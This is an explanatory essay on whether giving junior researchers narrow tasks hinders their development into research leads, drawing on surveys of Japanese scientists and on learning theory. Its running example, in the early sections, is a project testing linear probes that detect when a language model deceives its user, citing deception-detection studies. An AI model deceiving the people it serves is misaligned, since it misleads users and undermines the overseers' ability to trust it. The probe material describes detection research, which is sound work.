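# Whether narrow task assignments stunt junior researchers' growth into research leads

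## What counts as a narrow task, and what a research lead does

Scientists mostly learn to do research by joining projects that are already under way. Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate) join laboratories. Newcomers to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, may spend a few months in a fellowship program. The senior researcher in charge usually gives the newcomer a piece of an existing project, such as running an experiment or analyzing a dataset. This piece is a *narrow task assignment* if other people have already decided the question, the method and how the result will be used.

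The worry is that narrow task assignments produce people who can carry out research but cannot choose or direct it. A *research lead* chooses the questions, designs the projects and answers for the work of others, and someone who has only run other people's experiments may have practiced none of that. For *Adaptating Organization in Science*, Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013) interviewed 30 researchers and surveyed 396 heads of Japanese biology laboratories. Many interviewees described two types of laboratory, one that treats its members like factory workers and one that trains them as future researchers. One interviewee thought that people who obediently follow a lab head's instructions would never lead anything. Testing that opinion requires careful definitions.

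A *trainee* is any junior researcher learning under someone senior. The senior person is called a *supervisor* in a university and a *mentor* in an alignment program.

### The functions of a research project

In any empirical project, somebody has to choose the topic, form a hypothesis, plan the experiments, carry them out, analyze the data and write the paper. People who study scientific training call these jobs *functions*. Choosing the topic and forming the hypothesis are *upstream* functions because they determine what everyone else will do. The work that follows once the question and plan are set, such as carrying out experiments, is *downstream*.

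Most of the studies count writing as upstream work, even though it comes last, because, as Shibayama and colleagues explain, the writer chooses which results to use, often from several people's work, and interprets those that differ from the plan. Sometimes the writer has to return to the literature and rebuild the story. Much of what a project turns out to be about is decided during writing.

Studies in this literature define planning differently. Shibayama and colleagues use it to mean choosing the subject and hypothesis and making them workable, which is upstream work. *Early career training and development of academic independence*, a later survey of 188 life scientists at Japanese universities, uses five functions: setting the subject, formulating the hypothesis, planning an experiment, performing it and writing. Here "planning an experiment" means working out how to test a hypothesis,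 which is downstream work. Neither scheme lists analysis as a separate function. Shibayama and colleagues put data analysis under execution and the interpretation of results under writing, which seems about right, since deciding what a score means, unlike computing it, is not downstream work.

Downstream work can be very hard. In biology, it may require keeping organisms healthy through months of daily care and developing a protocol that nobody has yet made reliable. "Narrow" refers to how much the trainee decides, regardless of how hard the work is.

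*Functional autonomy* is how much responsibility a trainee has for each function. A student can have full charge of the experiments and no say in the topic, so autonomy is better described by a separate level for each function than by a single overall level. Surveys use a short rating scale for each function.

### A worked example: testing a deception probe

Suppose a small alignment project asks whether a *probe* can tell when a language model is deceiving its user. As a model processes text, each of its successive layers produces long lists of numbers, the model's internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier on those numbers. If $h$ is the list of activations for a response, the probe computes

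$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from examples and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means "probably deceptive". The hope is to catch a lie that reads like an honest answer.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) carried out a project of this kind on ten deception datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one, and trained a probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They then tested the probe on responses in which the model had or had not deceived someone.

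Now suppose a supervisor hands a trainee a finished probe and twelve named datasets, and asks for a table of scores. The project contains at least these decisions:

| Decision | Function | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which deception matters, in what setting, and who would act on an alarm | Topic | Supervisor |
| Whether omissions and exaggerations count, or only outright falsehoods | Topic | Supervisor |
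| Whether to expect one probe to catch every kind of deception | Hypothesis | Supervisor |
| Which language model to study | Planning | Supervisor |
| Which pair of honest and deceptive instructions to train on | Planning | Supervisor |
| Which factual statements to train on | Planning | Supervisor |
| Which layer of the model to read | Planning | Supervisor |
| Which words of a response to read, and how to combine them | Planning | Supervisor |
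| Which datasets to test on, including harmless text | Planning | Supervisor |
| Which examples to set aside for picking the best probe | Planning | Supervisor |
| What to compare the probe with | Planning | Supervisor |
| Which measure of success to use, and how many false alarms to tolerate | Planning | Supervisor |
| How to load and format the data, run the code and catch bugs | Carrying out | Trainee |
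| Whether an odd score is a bug, a bad dataset or a finding | Analysis | Supervisor, if the trainee mentions it |
| Whether to continue, change course or stop | Topic | Supervisor |
| What to claim, and with what caveats | Writing | Supervisor |

This trainee mostly misses out on planning, which the Japanese survey counts as downstream work. Most of the survey's respondents had major responsibility for both planning and performing experiments as doctoral students. A trainee who only runs the probe therefore has a narrower job than the typical "downstream" student in that sample, so results about those students may not fully apply.

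The choices in the supervisor's rows also differ greatly in how much they affect the result. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying four of the planning choices. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, the training statements 2.5%, and the choice of words to read 0.6%. The results were similar for a second, larger model. A trainee allowed to tune the layer could spend weeks on it and barely change the probe's performance.

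The choice of model can reverse the answer. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while probes on larger models trained to reason exceeded 90% accuracy. Deception is also hard to define. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) at first kept only fabrications and clear truths, because the full truth often can't be established for omissions and exaggerations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) labeled 163,016 transcripts by whether they contained *knowing* falsehoods, which required first deciding what it means for a model to know something.

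Someone also has to choose the measure of success. One common measure is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached 0.979. When its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A trainee told to report AUC would report a nearly perfect detector, but an operator who could tolerate only 1% false alarms would find that it missed about four in five deceptive cases.

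The row on odd scores describes work that can widen a narrow assignment. In Natarajan and colleagues' project, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which the model faces pressure to lie. Poor early results like this one led them to examine the datasets, where they found several quite different kinds of deception, and they developed the paper's main argument from that finding. They also read individual responses. In one, the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company and answered a question truthfully, but the standard probe marked the answer as deceptive. An alert trainee filling in a table could notice the 0.374, but whether they investigate it depends on whether they think it is their business to ask and whether the supervisor lets them follow it up.

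### What a research lead does

Hiring notices describe a research lead's job fairly concretely. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety institute, advertised for a *Research Lead* to set out a research agenda, explain how the work would reduce risk, and build and lead a team around it. The lead coaches junior staff and runs projects "where there may be unclear markers of progress or success." Candidates should already have a clear view of which research directions will matter most over the next few years. Palisade Research advertised for a *Research Lead* to guide a team's direction and mentor its researchers. On a smaller scale, a project lead at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, proposes a project, chooses the team and guides the work. The university equivalent is the principal investigator. *Transitioning to independence in medical research* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2025) dates the transition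 to independence from the first project a researcher runs in that role.

FAR.AI and Palisade both expect the lead to keep writing code, so the trainee who ran the probe has been practicing part of the job. A lead who could not spot a formatting bug in a dataset would be worse at the job.

But the trainee has not practiced committing to a question before anyone knows whether it has an answer, or dropping one after months of work. They also have not divided a project among other people, judged someone else's design, or defended a claim that turned out to be wrong. One of the lead's most important decisions is whether deception probes are worth anyone's next six months, compared with everything else the team could do. That decision is not in the table above because it comes before the project exists.

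That kind of judgment is called *research taste*, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing and which approaches are likely to work. It also covers smaller decisions, such as which strange result to investigate. It is slow to learn because it can take months to find out that a problem was badly chosen, whereas a bug may show up in minutes.

People can test for research taste, at least roughly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced safety researchers score AI-written research proposals. Before the researchers discussed their disagreements, their estimated agreement about which of two proposals was better was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and with only confident judgments and clear gaps in scores included, agreement was 77% on the 92 remaining pairs. Experts do seem to share some taste that a trainee could learn, although their agreement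 doesn't prove they are right. Taste may also be distinct from other research skills. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an analysis of applicants to an alignment fellowship, taste scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a composite of research, technical and soft skills. However, the fellowship had already screened those applicants on the composite, which tends to shrink a correlation.

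### Narrow tasks, narrow topics and close supervision

A narrow task is easy to confuse with a narrow topic. Someone who spends five years only on deception probes, but picks every question and designs every test, has a narrow topic and a very broad task. Running scripts for a different project each month is a narrow task, even though it covers many topics.

Breadth of topic is called *exploration*, meaning how far a trainee's topic departs from the supervisor's own work or from the conventions of the field. Evidence about exploration is not evidence about task assignments, because a student can work close to an advisor's topic and still design the whole project. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 new biomedical faculty in the United States and found that those whose research stayed closer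 to their advisors' won more grants and published more in their first ten years. In *Exaptation* (2024), long-term impact was highest among mentees who had moved a moderate distance from their mentors' topics. The two results differ somewhat, and neither shows who chose the research questions.

Close supervision is also different from a narrow task. It concerns how often the supervisor checks the work and how firmly they direct it. A trainee who owns the entire probe project might meet the mentor every morning and argue over each row of the table, while a trainee with a narrow task might receive the probe and the twelve datasets by email and hear nothing for a month.

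How long the narrow work lasts also matters. Running the probe for three weeks and then designing the follow-up study is an ordinary way to start, but five years of running other people's probes is a different kind of training. The surveys of academics are closer to measuring the latter, since they cover whole doctorates and postdocs. Some people do move on from narrow work. In the Japanese survey, the share of respondents with major responsibility for setting the subject rose from 46% during the doctorate to 58% in the first postdoc. Yet people with more responsibility at one stage tended to have more at the next, even among the 68% who had changed laboratories. This correlation could mean that early habits stick, or that both supervisors saw the same able person and trusted them.

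### What "stunted" could mean

To say that narrow work stunted a trainee is to compare them with how they would have developed after broader training. Researchers cannot observe this, so they compare different trainees using an outcome they can measure, and they don't all choose the same one. Laudel, Bielick and Gläser (2018) argue in *How can we explain the emergence and stability of academic career patterns?* that a scientist has several careers at once: an organizational career of posts held, a cognitive career of connected problems solved, and a community career of reputation among colleagues. Progress in one need not mean progress in the others, so the choice of outcome can affect whether a trainee appears stunted.

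Rank is part of the organizational career. The Japanese survey records whether someone is an assistant, associate or full professor. Rank is easy to count, but promotion also depends on how many posts exist, so many people who could lead will never hold the title. Stavropoulou and Viney cite figures in which only 18% of American biomedical researchers secure a tenure-track or permanent contract within ten years of the doctorate.

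Original work is part of the cognitive career, and the same survey measures it by whether any of a person's recent papers combines existing knowledge in a new way. In that survey, rank and originality were associated with different features of training, so a researcher who studied only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. Another possible outcome is whether a person leads papers, meaning that they direct the work instead of contributing a part.

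Researchers can also measure the *survival rate*, the share of trainees still active in academic research after a set number of years. It counts everyone who left as a loss, including those who went on to run research in a company. Excluding everyone who left, however, risks *survivor bias*, the error of judging a kind of training only by those who stayed in research. The Japanese survey has this problem because everyone in its main sample had already reached a faculty post and supervised a student.

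Testing trainees' skill comes closest to measuring what people mean by "stunted". Trainees choose a problem or design a study, and experts grade the result. But a test measures one day's performance, which may not predict how someone manages a team and a budget ten years later.

None of these measures separates people who cannot lead from people who would rather not. Laudel and colleagues interviewed 31 early-career physicists in Germany, and two of them preferred to keep doing research under someone else's direction, though it would probably mean leaving academia. In a table of ranks or survival rates, they would look the same as people whose training had not prepared them to lead.

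## Why doing only part of the research might hold a trainee back, or help

### Learning to choose problems by choosing them

People tend to get better at a decision by making it, seeing what happens and adjusting. The education theorist David Kolb described learning from experience in roughly this way. According to the summary of his account in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006), a person acts and sees the effect, then understands it well enough to anticipate it next time, and then grasps the general principle behind it.

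The main argument that narrow assignments do harm is that trainees don't learn to choose what to study. A trainee who receives a finished probe and twelve datasets gets feedback on their code many times a week. They change a loading script, the scores change, and they learn something about loading scripts. But they never get feedback on the choice of which kind of deception to study, because they didn't make it. If the project fails, they find out that it failed, but they had made no prediction and turned down no alternative, so they have no judgment of their own to correct.

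Even researchers who choose their own problems get very little feedback on their choices. If it takes nine months to find out whether a question was worth asking, a five-year doctorate has room for six attempts in sequence. The results are noisy, since a good question can fail because of a bad dataset, and nobody finds out how the rejected questions would have gone. A trainee whose supervisor makes one of those six choices loses a lot of practice. But six noisy results are so little to learn from that researchers probably develop much of their taste in problems by reading and by watching other people choose. A trainee in a lab with eight projects can learn from all eight choices, provided somebody explains why each project was chosen. They would learn more by writing down a guess about each project before the results came in.

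The research on Kolb's theory is largely inconclusive. Kirschner and colleagues cite a review of 101 quantitative studies that found low correlations and weak to medium effects. Those studies used Kolb's questionnaire about learning styles, so they are only loosely relevant to whether practice at choosing problems helps trainees choose better ones.

### Newcomers at the edge of real work

Apprentices in many trades start with small jobs and still become masters. In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger ask how this happens, and they call the process *legitimate peripheral participation*. The newcomer's part is "legitimate" because it belongs to the real work of the trade, and "peripheral" because it is only a part. Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* reproduces their case studies at length.

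A Yucatec Maya girl whose mother or grandmother is a midwife first sits in on massages and hears stories of difficult births. Later she runs errands, then gives some of the massages. Over the years she takes on more of the work, starting with the routine and tedious parts and ending with the delivery of the placenta, which matters most in that culture. The midwife hardly teaches. She hands over tasks because she is busy, and the girl can make sense of them because she has been around the whole job since childhood.

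Vai and Gola tailors in West Africa, whose apprenticeships averaged five years, learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. An apprentice first attached buttons and hemmed cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later learned to cut the cloth. Apprentices learned from sewing why the pieces were shaped as they were, so they knew what the cuts were for before making any. The order also kept beginners away from serious failures. In the probe project, a trainee following the same order would first interpret someone else's table of scores, then produce a table, then design a test, and finally choose the question. The trainee in the example starts in the middle of this sequence and doesn't move on to the other steps.

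On a US Navy ship, novice quartermasters worked through six positions in the team that plotted the ship's course into harbor, in the order that information passed from the depth sounder and sighting telescopes to the chart. Each position was narrow, but people moved on from it, so the senior members knew the junior jobs and could catch mistakes in them.

Lave and Wenger also describe an apprenticeship that went wrong. Supermarket managers taught each new apprentice butcher one task, usually running the automatic wrapping machine. An apprentice who did it competently stayed there until another apprentice arrived, which could take years. In some stores, apprentices at the machine could not see the journeymen (fully trained butchers) cutting meat. When a manager told one apprentice to take some trays back to the journeymen, the apprentice was afraid to enter the room.

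The managers did this because taking journeymen away from their work to teach raised the short-run cost of selling meat. Apprentices got more chances to cut meat in poor neighborhoods, where mistakes cost less. A research supervisor with a conference deadline has a similar reason to leave a reliable trainee running probes, so trainees can get stuck on a narrow task because they do it well.

The tailor's apprentice and the butcher's apprentice both did a small part of a real job. The tailor's apprentice had a view of the rest of the job and a next step, but the butcher's apprentice often lacked both. Research differs from both trades because nobody in a research group has seen the finished result, whereas everyone in a tailor's shop knows what a pair of trousers looks like. A research lead also has to decide whether a project is worth doing at all, and a tailor's apprenticeship offers little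 practice at that kind of decision.

### Making the supervisor's reasoning visible

An apprentice can watch a tailor sew, but most of the work of designing an experiment happens in someone's head. Collins, Brown and Newman (1987), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, adapted apprenticeship to mental skills. Collins and Brown later presented the idea to schoolteachers, with Ann Holum, in AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers. It has four basic parts, which would look something like this in the probe project:

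- **Modeling.** The expert does the task while explaining their thinking. The supervisor picks the pair of honest and deceptive instructions in front of the trainee and says why they rejected the other pairs.
- **Coaching.** The trainee tries, and the expert watches, gives hints and feedback, and chooses what the trainee should attempt next.
- **Scaffolding.** The expert does the parts that the trainee can't manage yet. The supervisor might choose the model and the datasets and leave the trainee to choose the measure of success.
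- **Fading.** The expert gradually withdraws this help. On the next project the trainee chooses the datasets too.

Fading eventually has to include the choice of problem. The AFT article says that pushing learners to find their own problems is critical to their learning to frame good ones. It adds that they need to be taught how to explore, because they don't yet know how to do it productively. A narrow task can therefore be good scaffolding in the first month, but if the trainee still gets the same kind of task in the third year, the scaffolding hasn't been faded.

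Collins and colleagues also want learners to understand the whole task before they practice its parts. They say a picture of the whole organizes learners' first attempts, so they can concentrate on carrying them out. It helps them make sense of corrections and guides them when they work alone. For example, a probe trainee who knows that an operator has to act on each alarm may see without being told that a high AUC isn't enough.

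This principle sometimes reverses the usual division of labor. In algebra, a teacher can do the low-level calculations so that students can concentrate on strategy. In the probe project, someone else would write the loading code while the trainee planned the test.

The article's most striking evidence comes from reading lessons in which pupils took turns playing the teacher by asking a question about a paragraph, summarizing it and predicting what would come next. In a pilot study, poor readers' scores on comprehension tests rose from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions, and were still at 60% six months later. These pupils practiced the whole activity on a small piece of text instead of drilling one subskill. But nobody can judge a research question as quickly as a teacher can judge a summary.

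Alan Schoenfeld's mathematics classes resemble research more closely. Students brought him difficult new problems to solve in class. Afterwards he went back over the solution, pointing out where they had considered alternatives and why they had tried one before another. A supervisor could do the same with a finished project, even one in which the trainee had only run the code.

### Why an open problem can overload a beginner

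Kirschner and colleagues base their case for guidance on the limits of working memory, where conscious thinking happens. People can hold about seven new items in it, or perhaps only four, and can probably process just two or three at a time. These limits disappear for material they already know well. Expert chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look, but they do no better than novices when the pieces are placed at random. A beginner with an open problem has to search through possible moves, which takes up the working memory needed for learning, so beginners can work on problems for a long time and learn almost nothing.

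A newcomer who had to make all sixteen decisions listed for the probe project would be in this position, and might well spend weeks on one that barely matters, such as which layer to probe.

The best evidence comes from experiments on *worked examples*, in which one group of students solves a set of problems, another studies the same problems with the solutions supplied, and both take a test. In the original experiments, on algebra, the students who studied the solutions learned more, and other researchers have repeated the result many times with different material. Learners are also poor judges of how much guidance they need, so a trainee's enthusiasm for less guidance is weak evidence that it is good for them. Kirschner and colleagues report that less able students who chose a less guided version of a course tended to enjoy it, even though they learned less.

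However, a worked example shows how to get from the problem to the solution. The trainee given the finished probe sees the results of the supervisor's planning but none of the reasoning, so they have no worked example of planning to learn from. Kirschner and colleagues' argument favors a supervisor who walks the trainee through a complete design over one who emails a finished probe. The argument applies less well to choosing a question, because open research questions, unlike algebra problems, have no known solution.

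Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) addressed research more directly in their reply to critics, *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*. They argued that half a century of effort had failed to isolate any sophisticated general problem-solving strategy that can be taught. They thought that knowing a field's theories and findings matters most for devising a new experiment. If so, research taste is largely knowledge, and trainees could acquire a lot of it before making any research decisions. Their reading might then matter more than how many decisions they control. But Deanna Kuhn, one of the critics, thought that science changes so fast that schools should put inquiry skills ahead of its current content.

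Knowledge is surely necessary, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The experienced safety researchers in the *TASTE* study knew their field, yet they hardly agreed about proposals until they discussed them. That suggests trainees can gain from hearing experts argue over a choice, even if they have no say in it.

### When to widen the task

Other critics argued that teachers can combine guidance with open problems. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, agreed that leaving students to discover things unaided works badly, but pointed out that good problem-based courses don't do that. Medical students working on a patient's case, for instance, keep a whiteboard with columns for the facts, their hypotheses, what they need to learn and what they will do next, and a facilitator presses them to explain their thinking. Hmelo-Silver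 and colleagues want this support to teach students both how to do a task and why to do it that way.

The combined results of many experiments fit that position fairly well. *Let's talk evidence* (de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of 164 studies in which explicit teaching beat unassisted discovery, but assisted inquiry beat explicit teaching. In another analysis, of 72 studies, adding guidance to inquiry improved learning by half a standard deviation. In *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper "Let's talk evidence"*, Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that many studies favoring inquiry had changed several things about the teaching at once. Yet they too want a "gradual release of control from instructor to learner", starting with full explanations and moving toward independent problem solving. They say the remaining dispute is about when and how to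 combine the two methods.

These studies mostly don't measure research ability. De Jong and colleagues deliberately focused on inquiry as a way to learn established science and largely set aside inquiry as a skill in itself. The evidence therefore applies best to a trainee's first months, when they are learning what the field already knows.

As learners gain expertise, the advantage of worked examples disappears and then reverses, because someone who can already produce the solution wastes effort studying it. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect that drew on 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. So the same narrow assignment could help a trainee in the first month and hold them back in the third year. A survey that averages someone's responsibilities over a whole doctorate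 would miss this change.

Wang and Shibayama (2021), in *Mentorship and creativity*, describe a similar trade-off in doctoral training. When the mentor makes the detailed decisions, the student can learn field-specific skills by watching. If the student makes them instead, the mentor has to coach the student's thinking, which may teach more general creative skills. Too much freedom can also cause problems. Hospital residents without enough supervision make medical errors, and people who work very independently can lose access to useful information. In Wang and Shibayama's own data on Japanese life scientists, creative mentors had more creative students in the long run only when the students had been given a lot of freedom.

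Nearly all these writers would start a newcomer on part of the job, or with a lot of help, and widen their responsibility later. They disagree about when to explain things. Sweller and colleagues want full explanations before independent work, whereas Hmelo-Silver and colleagues would often present the problem first and explain things as students need them. None of them recommends giving someone a task without explaining the reasons for it or providing a next step.

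### Four ways narrow work could block leadership

If trainees with narrow assignments do turn out to lead research less often, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest is lack of *practice*. People who never choose questions or design studies don't become good at it, for the reasons above.

Another explanation is that a trainee may have the skills to lead but lack the credit to prove it. A paper with twelve authors doesn't show who thought of the question, and a hiring committee may assume the senior author did. This could hurt a trainee who designed the study as much as one who only ran it.

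Narrow work could also weaken motivation. Wang and Shibayama cite earlier research suggesting that people put in more effort when they have more responsibility, and that creative workers value autonomy highly. A bored trainee may read less or leave research. But Wang and Shibayama leave motivation out of their account of mentors' long-term influence because motivation can change from one task to the next. On that view, a discouraged trainee should recover when the work improves, unless they have already left.

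Finally, *selection* may affect who does narrow work. Supervisors may give it to weaker trainees, in which case it is a sign of weakness and not its cause. Trainees also sort themselves by choosing supervisors. Wang and Shibayama think this self-sorting was limited in Japan, where students often join a lab as undergraduates, before they have any research record. In their survey, 86% of students had chosen a lab for its research area and only 23% for its research performance. But supervisors can still sort students after seeing them work. They may even give narrow work to stronger trainees, as happened with the butchers, when managers kept competent apprentices at the wrapping machine. If so, a simple comparison of careers will understate the harm of narrow work.

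| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main one | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Trainees do worse on tests of the particular functions they never had, and catch up once they get practice | Trainees who started out equally able do equally well on those tests, whatever work they had |
| Credit | Trainees do equally well on tests but get fewer lead posts, especially where employers can't tell who did what | The gap in posts is just as large when employers know each person's contribution |
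| Motivation | Trainees put in less effort and leave more often during narrow work, and those who stay recover when it widens | Trainees work just as hard and stay just as long, but still fall behind |
| Selection | The gap exists before supervisors assign the work, and mostly disappears among trainees of equal earlier ability | A gap appears even when chance decides who gets narrow work |

More than one explanation can be true at once. If a supervisor lets the slightly stronger of two students plan the experiments, that student may be much better at planning three years later, partly because they started out stronger and partly because they got more practice. Career records alone can't separate the effects of practice and credit, because a lack of either leads to fewer lead posts. A skill test can help separate those two, but it can't separate practice from selection unless someone also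 measured the trainees' ability before the work began.

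## Surveys linking trainees' tasks to their later careers

To test these explanations, researchers need to know which decisions each trainee made. Publication lists rarely show that, but researchers can ask people directly. Three studies of life scientists in Japan link survey answers to the trainees' later careers. Sotaro Shibayama, a professor at the University of Tokyo, co-wrote all three, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

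### Upstream responsibility and promotion

For *Early career training and development of academic independence*, Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama started with 1,697 people who earned life-science doctorates at 20 research-intensive universities between 1995 and 2011. They excluded 151 non-Japanese graduates, found 587 of the rest in academic jobs in 2017, and got 270 replies to a questionnaire. Their main analysis covers the 188 who had reached a faculty post and supervised at least one graduate student. The average age was 42.

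Respondents recalled their doctorate and first postdoc, and for each period rated their own responsibility for each of the five functions as 0 (none), 1 (minor) or 2 (major). The authors averaged the ratings for the upstream functions (including writing) into one score and those for the downstream functions (including planning) into another, then checked whether either score predicted a person's current rank.

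People who had more upstream responsibility as doctoral students held higher ranks. The coefficient was 1.039, and a result that strong would occur less than 1% of the time if there were no relationship. Because the coefficient has no natural unit, the study also gives differences in likelihood. Compared with someone who had no upstream responsibility, someone with major responsibility was 37% more likely to have become an associate professor and 8.2% more likely to have become a full professor. These differences appear to be in percentage points, and they account for sex, years since the doctorate, and papers published before the doctoral project began.

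That comparison is between two extremes. Having no upstream responsibility at all is probably rare, since 68% of respondents had major responsibility for forming the hypothesis as doctoral students, and 71% had it for writing. For a trainee who moves from minor to major responsibility, the difference would be perhaps half as large.

Downstream responsibility did not predict rank, but this is weak evidence that it has no effect, because most respondents had a lot of it and there was little variation to study. Wang and Shibayama, who surveyed similar laboratories, left performing experiments out of their measure because nearly all students had the main role in it. The responsibility ratings also don't record how much time respondents spent at the bench. Someone who ran experiments all week and also chose the question would score high on both the upstream and downstream scales. The survey therefore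 links lower rank to a lack of upstream work but provides no evidence that downstream work itself does damage.

Responsibility during the postdoc did not predict rank either, after adjustment for responsibility during the doctorate. That could mean that habits form early. But responsibility at the two stages tended to go together, and their effects are hard to separate with 188 people. The result is therefore too weak to show that greater responsibility during a postdoc comes too late to help someone whose doctorate was narrow.

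### Why promotion and originality came apart

Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama also checked whether each person had published an original paper in the previous five years. They counted a paper as original if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, which about 10% of papers do.

The kind of topic trainees worked on predicted originality, but upstream responsibility did not. Respondents rated their research as trainees on several scales, from traditional to up to date, from orthodox to heterodox in its methods, and from one discipline to several. Those whose doctoral research was at the unconventional end of these scales were 67% more likely to have recently published an original paper than those at the conventional end. Working in a niche, or on a topic the field had not yet recognized, made no clear difference.

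Some of this link may come from the measure of originality. A student who learns to work across two disciplines will probably keep citing journals from both, which raises the chance of an unusual pairing even if the ideas are ordinary.

The split between rank and originality bears on the explanations in the previous section. If practice in choosing questions improved students' research taste, we might expect students with upstream responsibility to later produce more original work as well as reach higher ranks. The credit explanation fits the pattern more easily, since a student who set the subject and wrote the paper has something to show a hiring committee. Or perhaps the students got useful practice in running a project and writing it up, which could help them get promoted without making their work more novel.

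However, pairs of journals are a poor measure of taste. Someone who picks the most important open question in a crowded field and answers it using only that field's literature would not count as original at all.

### Freedom under a creative supervisor

In 2010 Wang and Shibayama sent a questionnaire to 504 life-science professors, and 228 replied. They identified 685 doctoral students who had graduated under 143 of these professors between 2000 and 2011, and traced the students' careers and publications.

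Each professor rated the part that their students played in choosing the topic, forming the hypothesis, planning experiments, analyzing data and writing papers. "No role" counted as 0, a supplementary role as 0.5 and the main role as 1. The *autonomy score* is the average of the five ratings. If students in a laboratory take the main role in planning and analysis, a supplementary role in writing, and no role in the topic or hypothesis, the score is

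$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.5$$

A laboratory whose students have a supplementary role in every function also scores 0.5, although their training would be quite different. Wang and Shibayama also analyzed each function separately, and the results were largely consistent.

They measured creativity by the share of a person's papers that were novel, using the same test of unprecedented journal pairings. For the professor, they counted only papers published before the student's doctorate began. For the student, they calculated the share in each year once he or she had a faculty post, up to 12 years after graduation. This long-term analysis covers 252 former students of 100 professors.

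The statistical model includes an *interaction*, a term that lets the effect of autonomy depend on how creative the supervisor is. If $a$ is the autonomy score and $m$ is the share of the supervisor's papers that are novel, the model predicts the student's later share of novel papers as

$$-0.221\,m - 0.153\,a + 1.023\,(a \times m) + \text{other terms}$$

Wang and Shibayama use this equation to study the supervisor's influence, which grows as autonomy increases. But a trainee who wants to know whether more freedom is a good thing should hold the supervisor fixed and change the freedom. Going from no autonomy to full autonomy changes the predicted share by

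$$-0.153 + 1.023\,m$$

This is negative when $m$ is small and reaches zero at $m = 0.153/1.023$, or about 0.15. So the model predicts that more freedom leads to more novel work only if over 15% of the supervisor's papers are novel. The average in the sample was about 9%.

| Share of the supervisor's papers that are novel | Predicted change in the student's later share, from no autonomy to full autonomy |
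|---|---|
| 0% | −15.3 percentage points |
| 8.7% (the sample mean) | −6.4 points |
| 15% | about 0 |
| 16.4% (one standard deviation above the mean) | +1.5 points |
| 40% (the highest in the sample) | +25.6 points |

Taken literally, this means that freedom under an ordinary supervisor went with *less* novel work later. A drop of 6.4 points would be large, since the former students' average share was 11.7%, but it is again the difference between two extremes, no autonomy and full autonomy. A difference of one standard deviation in autonomy, which is more typical between two laboratories, would lower the share by about 1.8 points.

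These estimates are also very imprecise. The interaction has a standard error of 0.497, so it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Even if the −0.153 were exactly right, the interaction's 95% range of about 0.05 to 2.00 would put the crossing point anywhere from 8% to more than 100%, which no supervisor could reach. In a simpler model without the interaction, full autonomy lowered the later share by 5.2 points, with a 95% range from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 5. The sample can't show whether autonomy had any average effect on novelty, but there is better, though still modest, evidence that it does more good under a creative supervisor.

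The same calculation for work published during the doctorate puts the crossing point at only 5.5%, so students with an average supervisor seem to have benefited from autonomy at the time. *Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) might suggest the opposite, since it linked autonomy to lower output in the short term. But output is not the same as novelty, and the analysis of doctoral work included hundreds of students who were not in the long-term analysis.

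Wang and Shibayama found the long-term interaction only among students who were their laboratory's only graduate that year. That would make sense if freedom works best when the supervisor has time to talk through the student's decisions, as the cognitive apprenticeship model would predict. The interaction also appeared at lower-ranked universities but not at top ones, where students may have other people to learn from. Neither comparison is very reliable because the groups were so small.

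### Time spent finding a question

The most recent of the three studies, *Shaping scientific careers* (Mattsson and Shibayama, 2025), measures time spent on each topic instead of responsibility. It surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about their doctorate and postdoc, and tracked their publications for 15 years after the doctorate.

Novelty rose with time spent on a first topic, then fell. Mattsson and Shibayama think people at first gain from knowing a topic better but eventually get locked in. People who stayed too long were less likely to make novel discoveries even after they moved to other topics. Conversely, a trainee who runs scripts for a different project each month may never learn enough about any of them.

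The results on how people spent their time are more relevant to narrow assignments. Time spent in a preparatory phase, identifying and formulating the question, was associated with more novel work later, while time spent in the generation phase, producing results, was associated with less. Both associations lasted for more than ten years after the person had changed topics. A trainee who receives a finished probe and twelve datasets has almost no preparatory phase and a long generation phase.

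The gain from looking for questions lasted after people moved on from their first topic, which is some of the best survey evidence for the practice explanation. If the gain had been only knowledge of that topic, it should have faded. Mattsson and Shibayama conclude that trial and error in the preparatory phase teaches creative skills that carry over.

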